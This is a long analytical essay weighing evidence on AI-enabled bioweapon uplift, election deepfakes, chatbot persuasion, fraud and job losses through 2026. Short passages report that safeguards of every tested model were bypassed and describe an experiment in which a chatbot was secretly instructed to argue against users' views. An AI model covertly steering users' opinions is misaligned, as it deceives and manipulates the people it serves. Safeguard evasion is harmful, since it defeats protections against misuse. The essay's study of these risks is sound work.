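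Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company described five cases of researchers using Claude for advanced biology that could help with weapons, and banned the accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the company was uncertain what the researchers intended, but said they had disguised the purpose of their work and got round its regional restrictions. None of them used Fable 5 or more powerful related models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

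These cases suggest that the uplift trials have concentrated on the wrong people. Nearly all of the trials recruited novices, whereas the people Anthropic caught were working scientists, who can recognise bad answers and have the skills to use good ones. The cases don't show that anybody was building a weapon.

### Viruses designed by AI

The most striking result from a specialised tool is in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), which the journal Science published in August. A genome language model learns patterns from genetic sequences, much as a chatbot learns them from text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 of these genomes, and 16 produced working viruses.

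The result is impressive even though 95% of the designs failed. King and colleagues note that a single mutation can stop even the simplest genome from working. McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages* that AI was already good at designing proteins, but that a genome contains several genes. The Arc Institute's previous AI-designed genomes had existed only on a computer.

CAS, a scientific information service, reports that a mixture of the new viruses stopped bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus on which the designs were based. A comparable mixture of natural viruses failed. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. The finding is also a little worrying, because it shows that AI can produce a virus that overcomes a defence its natural relatives can't.

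These viruses can't infect people, and the study doesn't show that the method would work for viruses that can. CSIS pointed out that the work also needed experts and a well-equipped laboratory. Nobody could tell from the computer files alone which designs would work, so the researchers had to try 300 to find the 16 that did, and few novices could do that.

General models may soon make specialised tools easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some design work by themselves, which lets people use tools they couldn't have operated before. It also says that experts can use agents to test far more designs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) predicts that agents will coordinate several tools across a whole project, from the first idea to experiments in an automated laboratory.

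In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could look up the genetic sequences they needed but struggled to complete a design. If later models can complete designs reliably, many more people will be able to use the leading biology tools that RAND rated "red" for potential misuse, even if the tools themselves don't change. Those people will still have to make and test whatever the models design.

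### Why chemical and nuclear weapons are different

A poison doesn't reproduce, so the harm depends on how much of it an attacker can make and spread. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained chemists and its own factory when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack injured thousands of people and killed 14, far fewer than the 500 to 1,000 deaths that are roughly equivalent to $10 billion. The cult had also tried biological attacks, which caused no known deaths.

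AI that designs new toxic molecules adds fairly little to the danger, because the known ones are already deadly enough and a new one would be just as hard to produce in quantity. AI that gives practical advice on production would matter more. A state, or a group better organised than Aum, could still do serious harm with chemical weapons, but a single release could not spread as a pandemic does.

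Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a threat limited by something other than knowledge. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. Governments have therefore known for 60 years that a small team can design a bomb without AI.

The Manhattan Project's costs show that producing uranium and plutonium was the hard part of building the first atomic bombs. More than 80% of the budget went on the production plants, and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A perfect AI adviser would have helped mostly with the design work, though it could also have helped engineers run the plants better.

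Few governments have the material needed for a nuclear bomb, and international inspectors keep track of much of it. There is no similar barrier to making biological weapons, because living things multiply and much of the equipment is standard in hospitals and universities. AI advice of the same quality therefore helps someone making a biological weapon more than someone making a nuclear one.

### Rare disasters and physical controls

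The main argument for treating biological AI as a hazard is that an attack could do so much damage that even a small increase in its likelihood matters. Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost the world trillions of dollars. If an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion and AI raises the chance of one by the end of 2029 by 0.1 percentage points, AI adds $10 billion to the expected loss. Most of the damage would be irreversible.

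Critics can fairly object that the 0.1 is invented. If the true figure is 0.001, the expected loss falls to $100 million, and no existing evidence shows which figure is closer to the truth. But even a very small chance of such a disaster is worth some expense to avoid, so the argument still justifies special care with a narrow group of advances, though not restrictions on biological AI in general, most of which helps students, doctors and drug researchers.

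Another objection is that governments should control materials instead of information. The most important proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many laboratories buy it from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A company that finds a match can question the customer or refuse the order.

Screening has a big advantage over safeguards on AI models, because it works whichever model the attacker used, and even if they used none. Anyone can remove the safeguards on open-weight models, and those on closed models can be bypassed too. The UK AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took its experts ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

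Screening DNA orders only protects people if nearly all suppliers do it, since an attacker needs just one that doesn't. It is also better at recognising copies of known threats than new designs, so it should work best against novices and become less effective as design tools improve. A state can make its own DNA and avoid screening altogether.

Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly can't block a state's bioweapons programme and have to deter it, according to a policy analysis reported in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The analysis proposes nine layers of defence.

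The supporters of physical controls are probably right about lone novices. AI advice is of limited use to someone who can't obtain the materials, and screening is a far smaller burden than withholding a useful model from millions of people. Their argument is weaker for trained scientists. A researcher at a legitimate institute has a plausible reason to order many kinds of DNA, already knows how to work with it, and probably gains more from the newest models than any novice does.

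## Have the warnings about fake media, persuasion and fraud come true?

The warnings were mostly right about what people would do with AI, but the effects have so far been smaller than many feared. Propagandists use AI to write fake news, campaigns use it to fabricate statements by their opponents, and criminals use it to clone voices. But there is no good evidence that AI fakes have changed the result of a national election, and the FBI links only about 4% of reported losses from internet crime to AI.

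### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The company released the model in stages, starting with a small version and publishing the full one in November.

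By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but only as a demonstration. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to publish. The increase looks much larger when the full model is compared with a still smaller version, which scored 6.07.

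Nine months was a short test, and GPT-2 wrote unreliably, sometimes describing fires burning under water. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved, and it was right. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. The operation had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. The 2019 warning identified real misuses, but it gave no date or scale for them, so it can't be judged as a forecast of serious harm.

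### Deepfakes in elections

Forecasts for 2024 were more specific. The US presidential election that year was supposed to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned of a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan later examined all 78 uses of AI in that year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide. They reported that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

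Simpler tricks were also more common. Another project's collection of false claims about the US election contained seven times as many "cheap fakes", which are made without AI, as AI-generated fakes. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of an opposition leader so that he appeared to predict his own defeat. An impersonator could have recorded even the best-known deepfake of the year, a phone message in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man behind it was fined $6 million.

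Seventy-eight cases is a surprisingly small number for a year of elections across the world, and journalists probably missed many fakes that people shared in private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were judging their own forecast. But they published the cases and their reasoning, so others can check the result.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns used far more AI. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had found at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, and just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported 220 advertisements and $137 million in spending by 11 October, compared with $50,000 spent in the whole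 2024 cycle.

James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets of AI-generated political ads. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico declares that Jesus was a "radical feminist". Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

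Talarico's victory doesn't show that the advertisements had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, write that basic questions about how well the technology works remain open. Still, two national elections have passed without the disaster the strongest warnings described.

### An audience is harder to get than a fake

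The 220 advertisements cost about $620,000 each on average. Making a fake video costs very little, so most of that money presumably went to showing them to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is the main reason the forecasts failed. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but production was rarely what limited propaganda, and AI doesn't make it cheaper to reach people.

People also have to believe what they see. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false stories mostly persuade people who already agree with the message, and that those people will accept a crude fake almost as readily as a good one. The Iranian operation fits this explanation, since ChatGPT could supply the articles but the operatives needed real news outlets for readers and credibility.

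*Generative Propaganda* (2025) puts less weight on cost and distribution and more on social context. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, because a fake that fools people could get them sued or damage their reputation. This suggests that laws and social disapproval have helped limit deception, which could become more common if they weakened.

Election deepfakes therefore fail two of the tests for a serious hazard. They simplify a step that was not the bottleneck, and they add little to what people could already do with ordinary editing software. The most likely exceptions are fakes that need to fool people for only an hour, such as a false evacuation order during a flood, because people may act before anyone can correct them.

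Chatbots could be a different matter, because they already have an audience and many of their users trust them.

### Debate champions and a quiet chatbot

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is once someone is talking to it, using four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

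The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

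AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its average message was 294 words long and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted an AI to roughly human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims in a conversation than on how many were accurate, and people largely couldn't tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

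In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. However, the canvassers had to work by text, which may have made them less persuasive than usual.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

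*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's views when they haven't asked it for an argument. The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group received no persuasion.

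The researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The two experiments are easy to reconcile. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to sit through the message, so they measured only whether people accepted it. The covert experiment also depended on people receiving the message, and 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a subject with many natural openings and later added features to create more.

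Missed messages explain only part of the difference. On the researchers' full scale of opinion, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Only about half of the covert group received the intended argument, and those who did moved about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation. A passing remark persuades people much less than a sustained argument, and the typical covert conversation contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

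The comparison also makes open persuasion look a little stronger than it is, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as quickly as the effects in the British experiments, the gap would be much smaller after a few months.

AI has therefore probably become an exceptionally good persuader, as Karnofsky's tripwire anticipated, but there is not yet a way to get large numbers of people to listen to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that frontier models also outperform standard campaign advertisements. However, people have to start a conversation with a chatbot before it can persuade them, whereas advertisements can reach people who did not seek them out.

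Serious harm would most plausibly come from a company quietly instructing a popular chatbot to favour one side. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election. A determined company could also train its model to be more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not try. But users in their study rated the covertly instructed chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Outsiders can also easily check for this by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and looking for changes in its answers. Covert persuasion doesn't currently pass the tests for serious harm, but it deserves that sort of monitoring.

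### Cloned voices, fake videos and fraud

Fraudsters have an advantage over political persuaders because their victims often want to talk. Somebody who thinks they have found a partner or a profitable investment may exchange messages for weeks. Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia have used trafficked people to write such messages, and AI can now produce thousands of different conversations at once.

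The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows how much of the reported loss involved AI, as far as victims could tell.

| Type of crime | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support scams | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
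| Romance and family-emergency scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Job scams | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

Calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble get the most publicity of any fraud, but their losses are among the smallest, at a little over $5 million. Attacks on companies can cost much more. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after fraudsters used fake versions of its managers on a video call, but it would take 400 such cases to reach $10 billion.

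Total reported losses have increased every year, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. AI is not clearly to blame, because losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot, and have grown more slowly since, by between 21% and 33% a year. The FBI has only one year of figures on AI-assisted fraud, so there is no official trend yet.

Banks and the police can stop some payments if victims report them quickly. An FBI operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented an estimated $500 million in losses since 2024. The American Bankers Association Foundation has worked with the FBI on a guide to spotting deepfakes, but such advice will become less useful as the fakes improve. Calling the relative or manager back on a known number is a better defence because it works however good the fake is.

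These measures are less effective against the largest category, fraud involving cryptocurrency, which made up about $659 million of the $893 million linked to AI. A bank usually can't recover cryptocurrency once the customer has sent it. American banks also generally don't have to refund customers who were tricked into approving a payment, whereas British banks have had to refund most such victims of bank-transfer fraud since 2024, up to £85,000. Karnofsky's expectation that banks will adapt is therefore more convincing for some kinds of fraud and some countries than for others.

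Social media companies are better placed to stop investment scams before any money moves, because many begin with an advertisement or a message from a stranger. Kapoor and Narayanan note that large platforms have long removed networks of scammers, but that some arguably spend too little on it.

Of the dangers in this section, fraud comes closest to the threshold for serious harm. If losses linked to AI grow by 26% a year, the rate for all reported losses in 2025, they will total about $5.5 billion from 2027 to 2029. Growth of slightly more than 50% a year would take them past $10 billion. Because many cases never reach the FBI, the worldwide total may well pass $10 billion sooner.

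As with hacking, though, AI didn't necessarily cause every loss that involved it. A victim who saw a fake video of a celebrity might have fallen for a fake written endorsement instead. Fraud probably passes the test of size, and cheap countermeasures have not stopped its growth. But nobody has measured AI's marginal risk well enough to say whether it will add $10 billion in losses.

### Does the loss of trust escape measurement?

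Many of the experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues still rank false information among the worst dangers of AI. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called it the most severe short-term risk in the world. The best argument for this view is that studies of single elections and single conversations measure the wrong kind of damage.

Deepfakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. Once people know that any video might be fake, a politician caught on camera taking a bribe can claim that AI made it. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it a real danger, though they reject most of the alarm about election deepfakes. If citizens doubt genuine evidence, they could find it harder to agree on who won an election or whether a vaccine is safe.

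An experiment would have trouble detecting this, because if trust falls everywhere at once, there is no unaffected group for comparison. By contrast, Velez and colleagues could measure persuasion because some of their participants had an ordinary chatbot. Chatbots don't yet solve the problem. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular ones in 2026, most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, even their own.

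This argument is serious, but damage being hard to measure isn't evidence that it is happening. Trust in the news was falling long before deepfakes, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame on political polarisation and the collapse of newspapers' income. People have had similar fears before. In 1912, American legislators considered a bill to ban editing photographs of people without their consent.

Researchers could measure part of the loss of trust by showing people a mix of real and fake videos every year and recording how often they reject the real ones. A steep rise would support the pessimists. Without such results, a slow loss of trust is a reasonable worry, but there is little basis for predicting that AI will make it a serious harm by the end of 2029.

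## When does an AI advance threaten jobs and wages?

An AI advance threatens jobs and wages when employers can use it to replace people faster than they can find comparable work. By late 2026 this had not happened across the economy of the US, the country with the most detailed data, but young people there were finding it harder to start careers in the occupations where AI can do the most. Employers, unlike fraudsters, usually need a long time to start using a new AI ability, because they have to fit it into work that other people depend on.

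### Exposure, replacement and assistance

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do, or help with, a large share of its tasks. Exposure alone doesn't predict job loss, because AI may do a task instead of a worker (replacement) or help the worker do it (assistance). For example, a call-centre clerk and a lawyer can be equally exposed even if AI answers calls in place of the clerk but helps the lawyer by drafting letters.

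Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) finds that actual use of AI is still a fraction of what is feasible. Workers in the most exposed occupations are more likely to be older, female, highly educated and well paid, so they are quite different from the factory workers who lost jobs to earlier machines.

AI that only assists workers can also reduce the number of jobs. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The council had roughly 35 staff when he led it. With AI assisting ten of them, it might not need all of the others.

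### From a new ability to a lost job

Suppose a new model can process insurance claims as well as a trained clerk. Before insurers can use it, a software company has to turn it into a product by connecting it to their records, testing it on unusual claims and settling who pays for its mistakes.

An insurer then has to buy the product. Security checks, annual budgets and contracts with existing suppliers delay the purchase. Price is rarely the obstacle. According to *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. Despite such delays, two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40% two years earlier (Smith, 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*). Some of them may only have a few employees who write emails with a chatbot.

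Reorganising the work often takes longest. If a manager at an insurer has to approve every claim and can approve 40 a day, the insurer will settle at most 40 a day, however fast the AI reads them. To save much money, the insurer has to change its approval rules, retrain staff and find someone to handle the claims that the AI gets wrong.

AI usually affects jobs first by reducing hiring, since employers pay no severance when they leave a post empty. About 2.1% of American workers quit their jobs in October 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). A company that lost staff at that rate every month and replaced nobody would shrink by 22% in a year without dismissing anyone. Hiring can also fall before the AI is in use, because firms may change their hiring plans in anticipation (Revelio Labs, 2026, *AI Labor Market Tracker*). Some firms may therefore be cutting back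 because of AI that later disappoints them.

Lay-offs follow if too few people leave by themselves, or if a recession forces the insurer to cut costs at once.

Cheaper claims processing may lower the price of insurance, so that more people buy it and the insurer needs more staff for the work AI can't do. Casey Mulligan, another economist who worked at the council, found that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists, EconoTimes reports. According to *Payrolls to Prompts*, demand for people who deploy and maintain AI could also grow faster than other jobs disappear. But the new jobs may come years later, be in another city, or require different skills, so many former clerks could be worse off even if the country as a whole gains.

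The advances that most threaten jobs are therefore those that shorten this chain. An agent that can use the insurer's existing software through the same screens as a clerk needs less custom engineering and lets the insurer keep its present workflow. If the agent is more reliable, the insurer can stop checking every claim. If the insurer's software supplier adds AI in a routine update, the insurer doesn't have to make a new purchase. A record score in a mathematics contest shortens none of these steps, and a further fall in price makes little difference when AI is already so much cheaper than labour.

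### Eight million jobs, slowly or quickly

Suppose AI eliminates 8 million American jobs, about one in twenty. That is about 67,000 jobs a month if it happens over ten years, or about 667,000 a month if it happens over one. By comparison, there were 5.2 million job separations (departures from a job for any reason) in October 2026, including 3.3 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs and dismissals, according to official figures in webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). The country has roughly 32 million white-collar jobs, according to a chart in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

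| 8 million jobs removed | Over ten years | Over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs removed per month | 67,000 | 667,000 |
| Compared with all separations | 1.3% | 13% |
| Compared with lay-offs and dismissals | 4% | 42% |
| Share of white-collar jobs lost each month, if all the losses were there | 0.2% | 2.1% |

At the slower pace, the losses would be hard to see in the monthly statistics. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that when the government published its November jobs report, it also cut its estimate of job growth in September and October by 78,000, which is more jobs than AI would eliminate in a month at that pace. The faster pace would be nearly twice the average rate of job loss during the financial crisis, when the country lost almost 9 million jobs in about two years.

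If all the losses were in white-collar work, employers could manage the slower pace by not replacing some of the workers who leave. At the faster pace, they would need to cut 2.1% of white-collar jobs every month, equal to the monthly quit rate for the whole economy. People also quit less often when other jobs are scarce, so employers would have to lay off large numbers of workers.

The pace matters more than the total because it determines how much pay workers lose for each job cut. Suppose that in the slow case 10% of the jobs end in a lay-off, and each person laid off loses three months' pay at $5,000 a month. The lost pay comes to $12 billion over ten years. In the fast case, suppose 80% end in a lay-off and each person is out of work for nine months because so many others are looking too. The lost pay is then $288 billion, 24 times as much for the same number of jobs. The lay-off rates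 and times out of work are invented, but both would rise with the pace.

### Weak hiring, few lay-offs

At the end of 2026, American employers were hiring few people and laying off few. Employment fell by 6,000 in November, Rainey reports, although analysts had expected it to grow by about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, partly because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Employers laid off or dismissed 324,000 fewer people in October than a year earlier. Irwin found that vacancies had risen by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI.

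The main evidence of damage comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by three Stanford economists, revised in August 2026, uses records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the results in *No Widespread Displacement*. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025.

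Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose where AI mostly assists workers. Young people also fared worse in work that depends on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well.

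Other economists have traced the problem to hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were not losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. In a report that Irwin and Brown describe, researchers estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace, and concluded that the gap came more from employers not hiring than from dismissals.

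Yet two other recent studies found no clear effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for a first job. Compared with graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees, they showed no statistically significant rise in unemployment. This was true even when the count included "sidelined" graduates, who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. In October the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, EconoTimes reports.

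### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the studies comes from counting different people. If a graduate fails to become an analyst and works in a café instead, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would count one fewer worker in an AI-exposed occupation, while Fairlie and Wu would count the graduate as employed.

| Researchers | What they measured | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people's jobs in exposed occupations, in ADP's records | Whether the people not hired found other work |
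| Kaymak | Unemployment, and moves in and out of it, by occupation | People who stopped looking, or settled for a worse job |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates without work | Graduates in worse jobs than they would once have got |
| Yale Budget Lab | Employment, unemployment and the mix of occupations | Effects on a group too small to change the totals |
| Researchers cited by Irwin and Brown | White-collar jobs compared with the earlier trend | How much of the shortfall is due to AI |

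Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes an earlier round of the Yale research, which found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had stayed remarkably steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers' method is good at detecting broad change, but it could miss a steep fall in the hiring of young workers, who are such a small part of the workforce that those shares might barely change.

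The data sources also differ. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that the household survey has a much smaller sample than ADP's records, which makes narrow age groups hard to study. But ADP's customers may not be typical of all employers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge finding larger gaps than national surveys show.

Some of the trouble also started too early for AI to have caused it. In a summary of research, Nemecek reports that 2021 and 2022 graduates were already entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. White-collar employers had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so they had reason to cut back anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But the gap shrinks when they account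 for education, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

The age pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Iscenko and Millet (2026) imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so no 22-year-olds are left and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, while the other age groups stay the same size. A general hiring freeze can therefore look as if employers are avoiding young workers in particular. The contrast between occupations where AI replaces tasks and those where it assists workers is better evidence, because there is no obvious reason for a freeze caused by interest rates to affect the two differently.

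Some of the apparent conflicts are easier to resolve. Economists at the Dallas Fed, another regional branch of the US central bank, found that young people's employment fell in exposed occupations mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the workforce. Kaymak attributed a rise in unemployment, rather than a fall in employment, to longer job searches. Neither found that lay-offs were the main cause.

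AI is probably responsible for part of the weakness in hiring. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, call it an important but not dominant factor. The rate at which unemployed people find jobs has fallen since mid-2023, and workers less exposed to AI account for roughly half of that fall, so something besides AI must also be making it harder to find work.

### Is AI lowering pay instead?

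Employers could also respond to AI by paying people less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. Edlich and Slok estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, which would be above the $10 billion threshold for serious harm.

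Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay. Their pay data exclude bonuses and shares, but that can't explain much of the difference, because Edlich and Slok found the largest losses among low-paid service workers, who receive few of either. Low-paid workers' wages rose unusually fast just after the pandemic and then more slowly, which could produce a similar pattern without AI. Edlich and Slok both work for an investment firm, and one study of this kind isn't enough to establish such a large loss. Some of the $28 billion would have gone to customers or owners, so the economy as a whole lost less.

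### What the data rule out

AI had not caused mass job loss in the United States by autumn 2026. Employers could not have been cutting a net 667,000 jobs a month while unemployment was around 4% and lay-offs were falling. A large wave of lay-offs confined to occupations exposed to AI is also unlikely to have happened, since researchers who looked for one found slower hiring instead.

Smaller job losses could easily have gone undetected. The American workforce has about 170 million people, so another 300,000 young people out of work would raise the unemployment rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even if AI had caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, the loss would average about 31,000 jobs a month since ChatGPT's release, less than half the slower pace in the example above. Fairlie and Wu's result doesn't rule out an effect on graduates either, because the survey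 reaches only about 60,000 households, few of which include a recent graduate.

Low lay-off numbers can also hide hardship among people who lose their jobs. Goldman Sachs found that displaced workers aged 35 and over were the worst affected and took about five weeks longer to find work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

### Gradual change or a sudden break?

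Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through workplaces, and the record so far supports them. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the whole building around smaller motors, which took decades. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. If the gap for young workers keeps widening by about 4 percentage points a year, it will reach roughly a third by the end of 2029. That would be a serious setback for people starting their careers, but most other workers would still have time to adjust.

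Others expect much faster change. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*).

The best argument for a break from the past concerns an AI that could do everything a remote worker does. It would read messages, join calls, use the same software as other staff and learn the job from colleagues. An employer could put it in a vacant post much like a new recruit, without waiting for a special product or redesigning the work. Training a thousand people takes months, but once one copy of the AI had learned a job, the employer could run a thousand copies.

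An AI that could completely replace a remote worker would weaken the forces that have protected workers. When an essential part of a service still needs a person, making the rest cheaper can increase demand for that person. If AI could do every part, employers would meet the extra demand by running more AI. Retraining would also help less, because a displaced accountant who learned another office job would face competition from the same AI there. Studies of the past four years can't test this, because employers have not had such an AI.

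Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was related to whether an occupation allowed remote work. This fits the argument, but the evidence is thin and could have other explanations, such as firms moving remote jobs abroad.

Even an AI that could fully replace remote workers would be adopted with some delay. Some work legally requires a licensed person, many customers want a human to be responsible, and a company would be reckless to give thousands of agents access to its accounts before testing a few. A big firm might therefore take a year or two to replace a department. That would be much faster than the spread of electricity, and possibly too fast for the department's workers to find similar work if their employer's competitors were doing the same.

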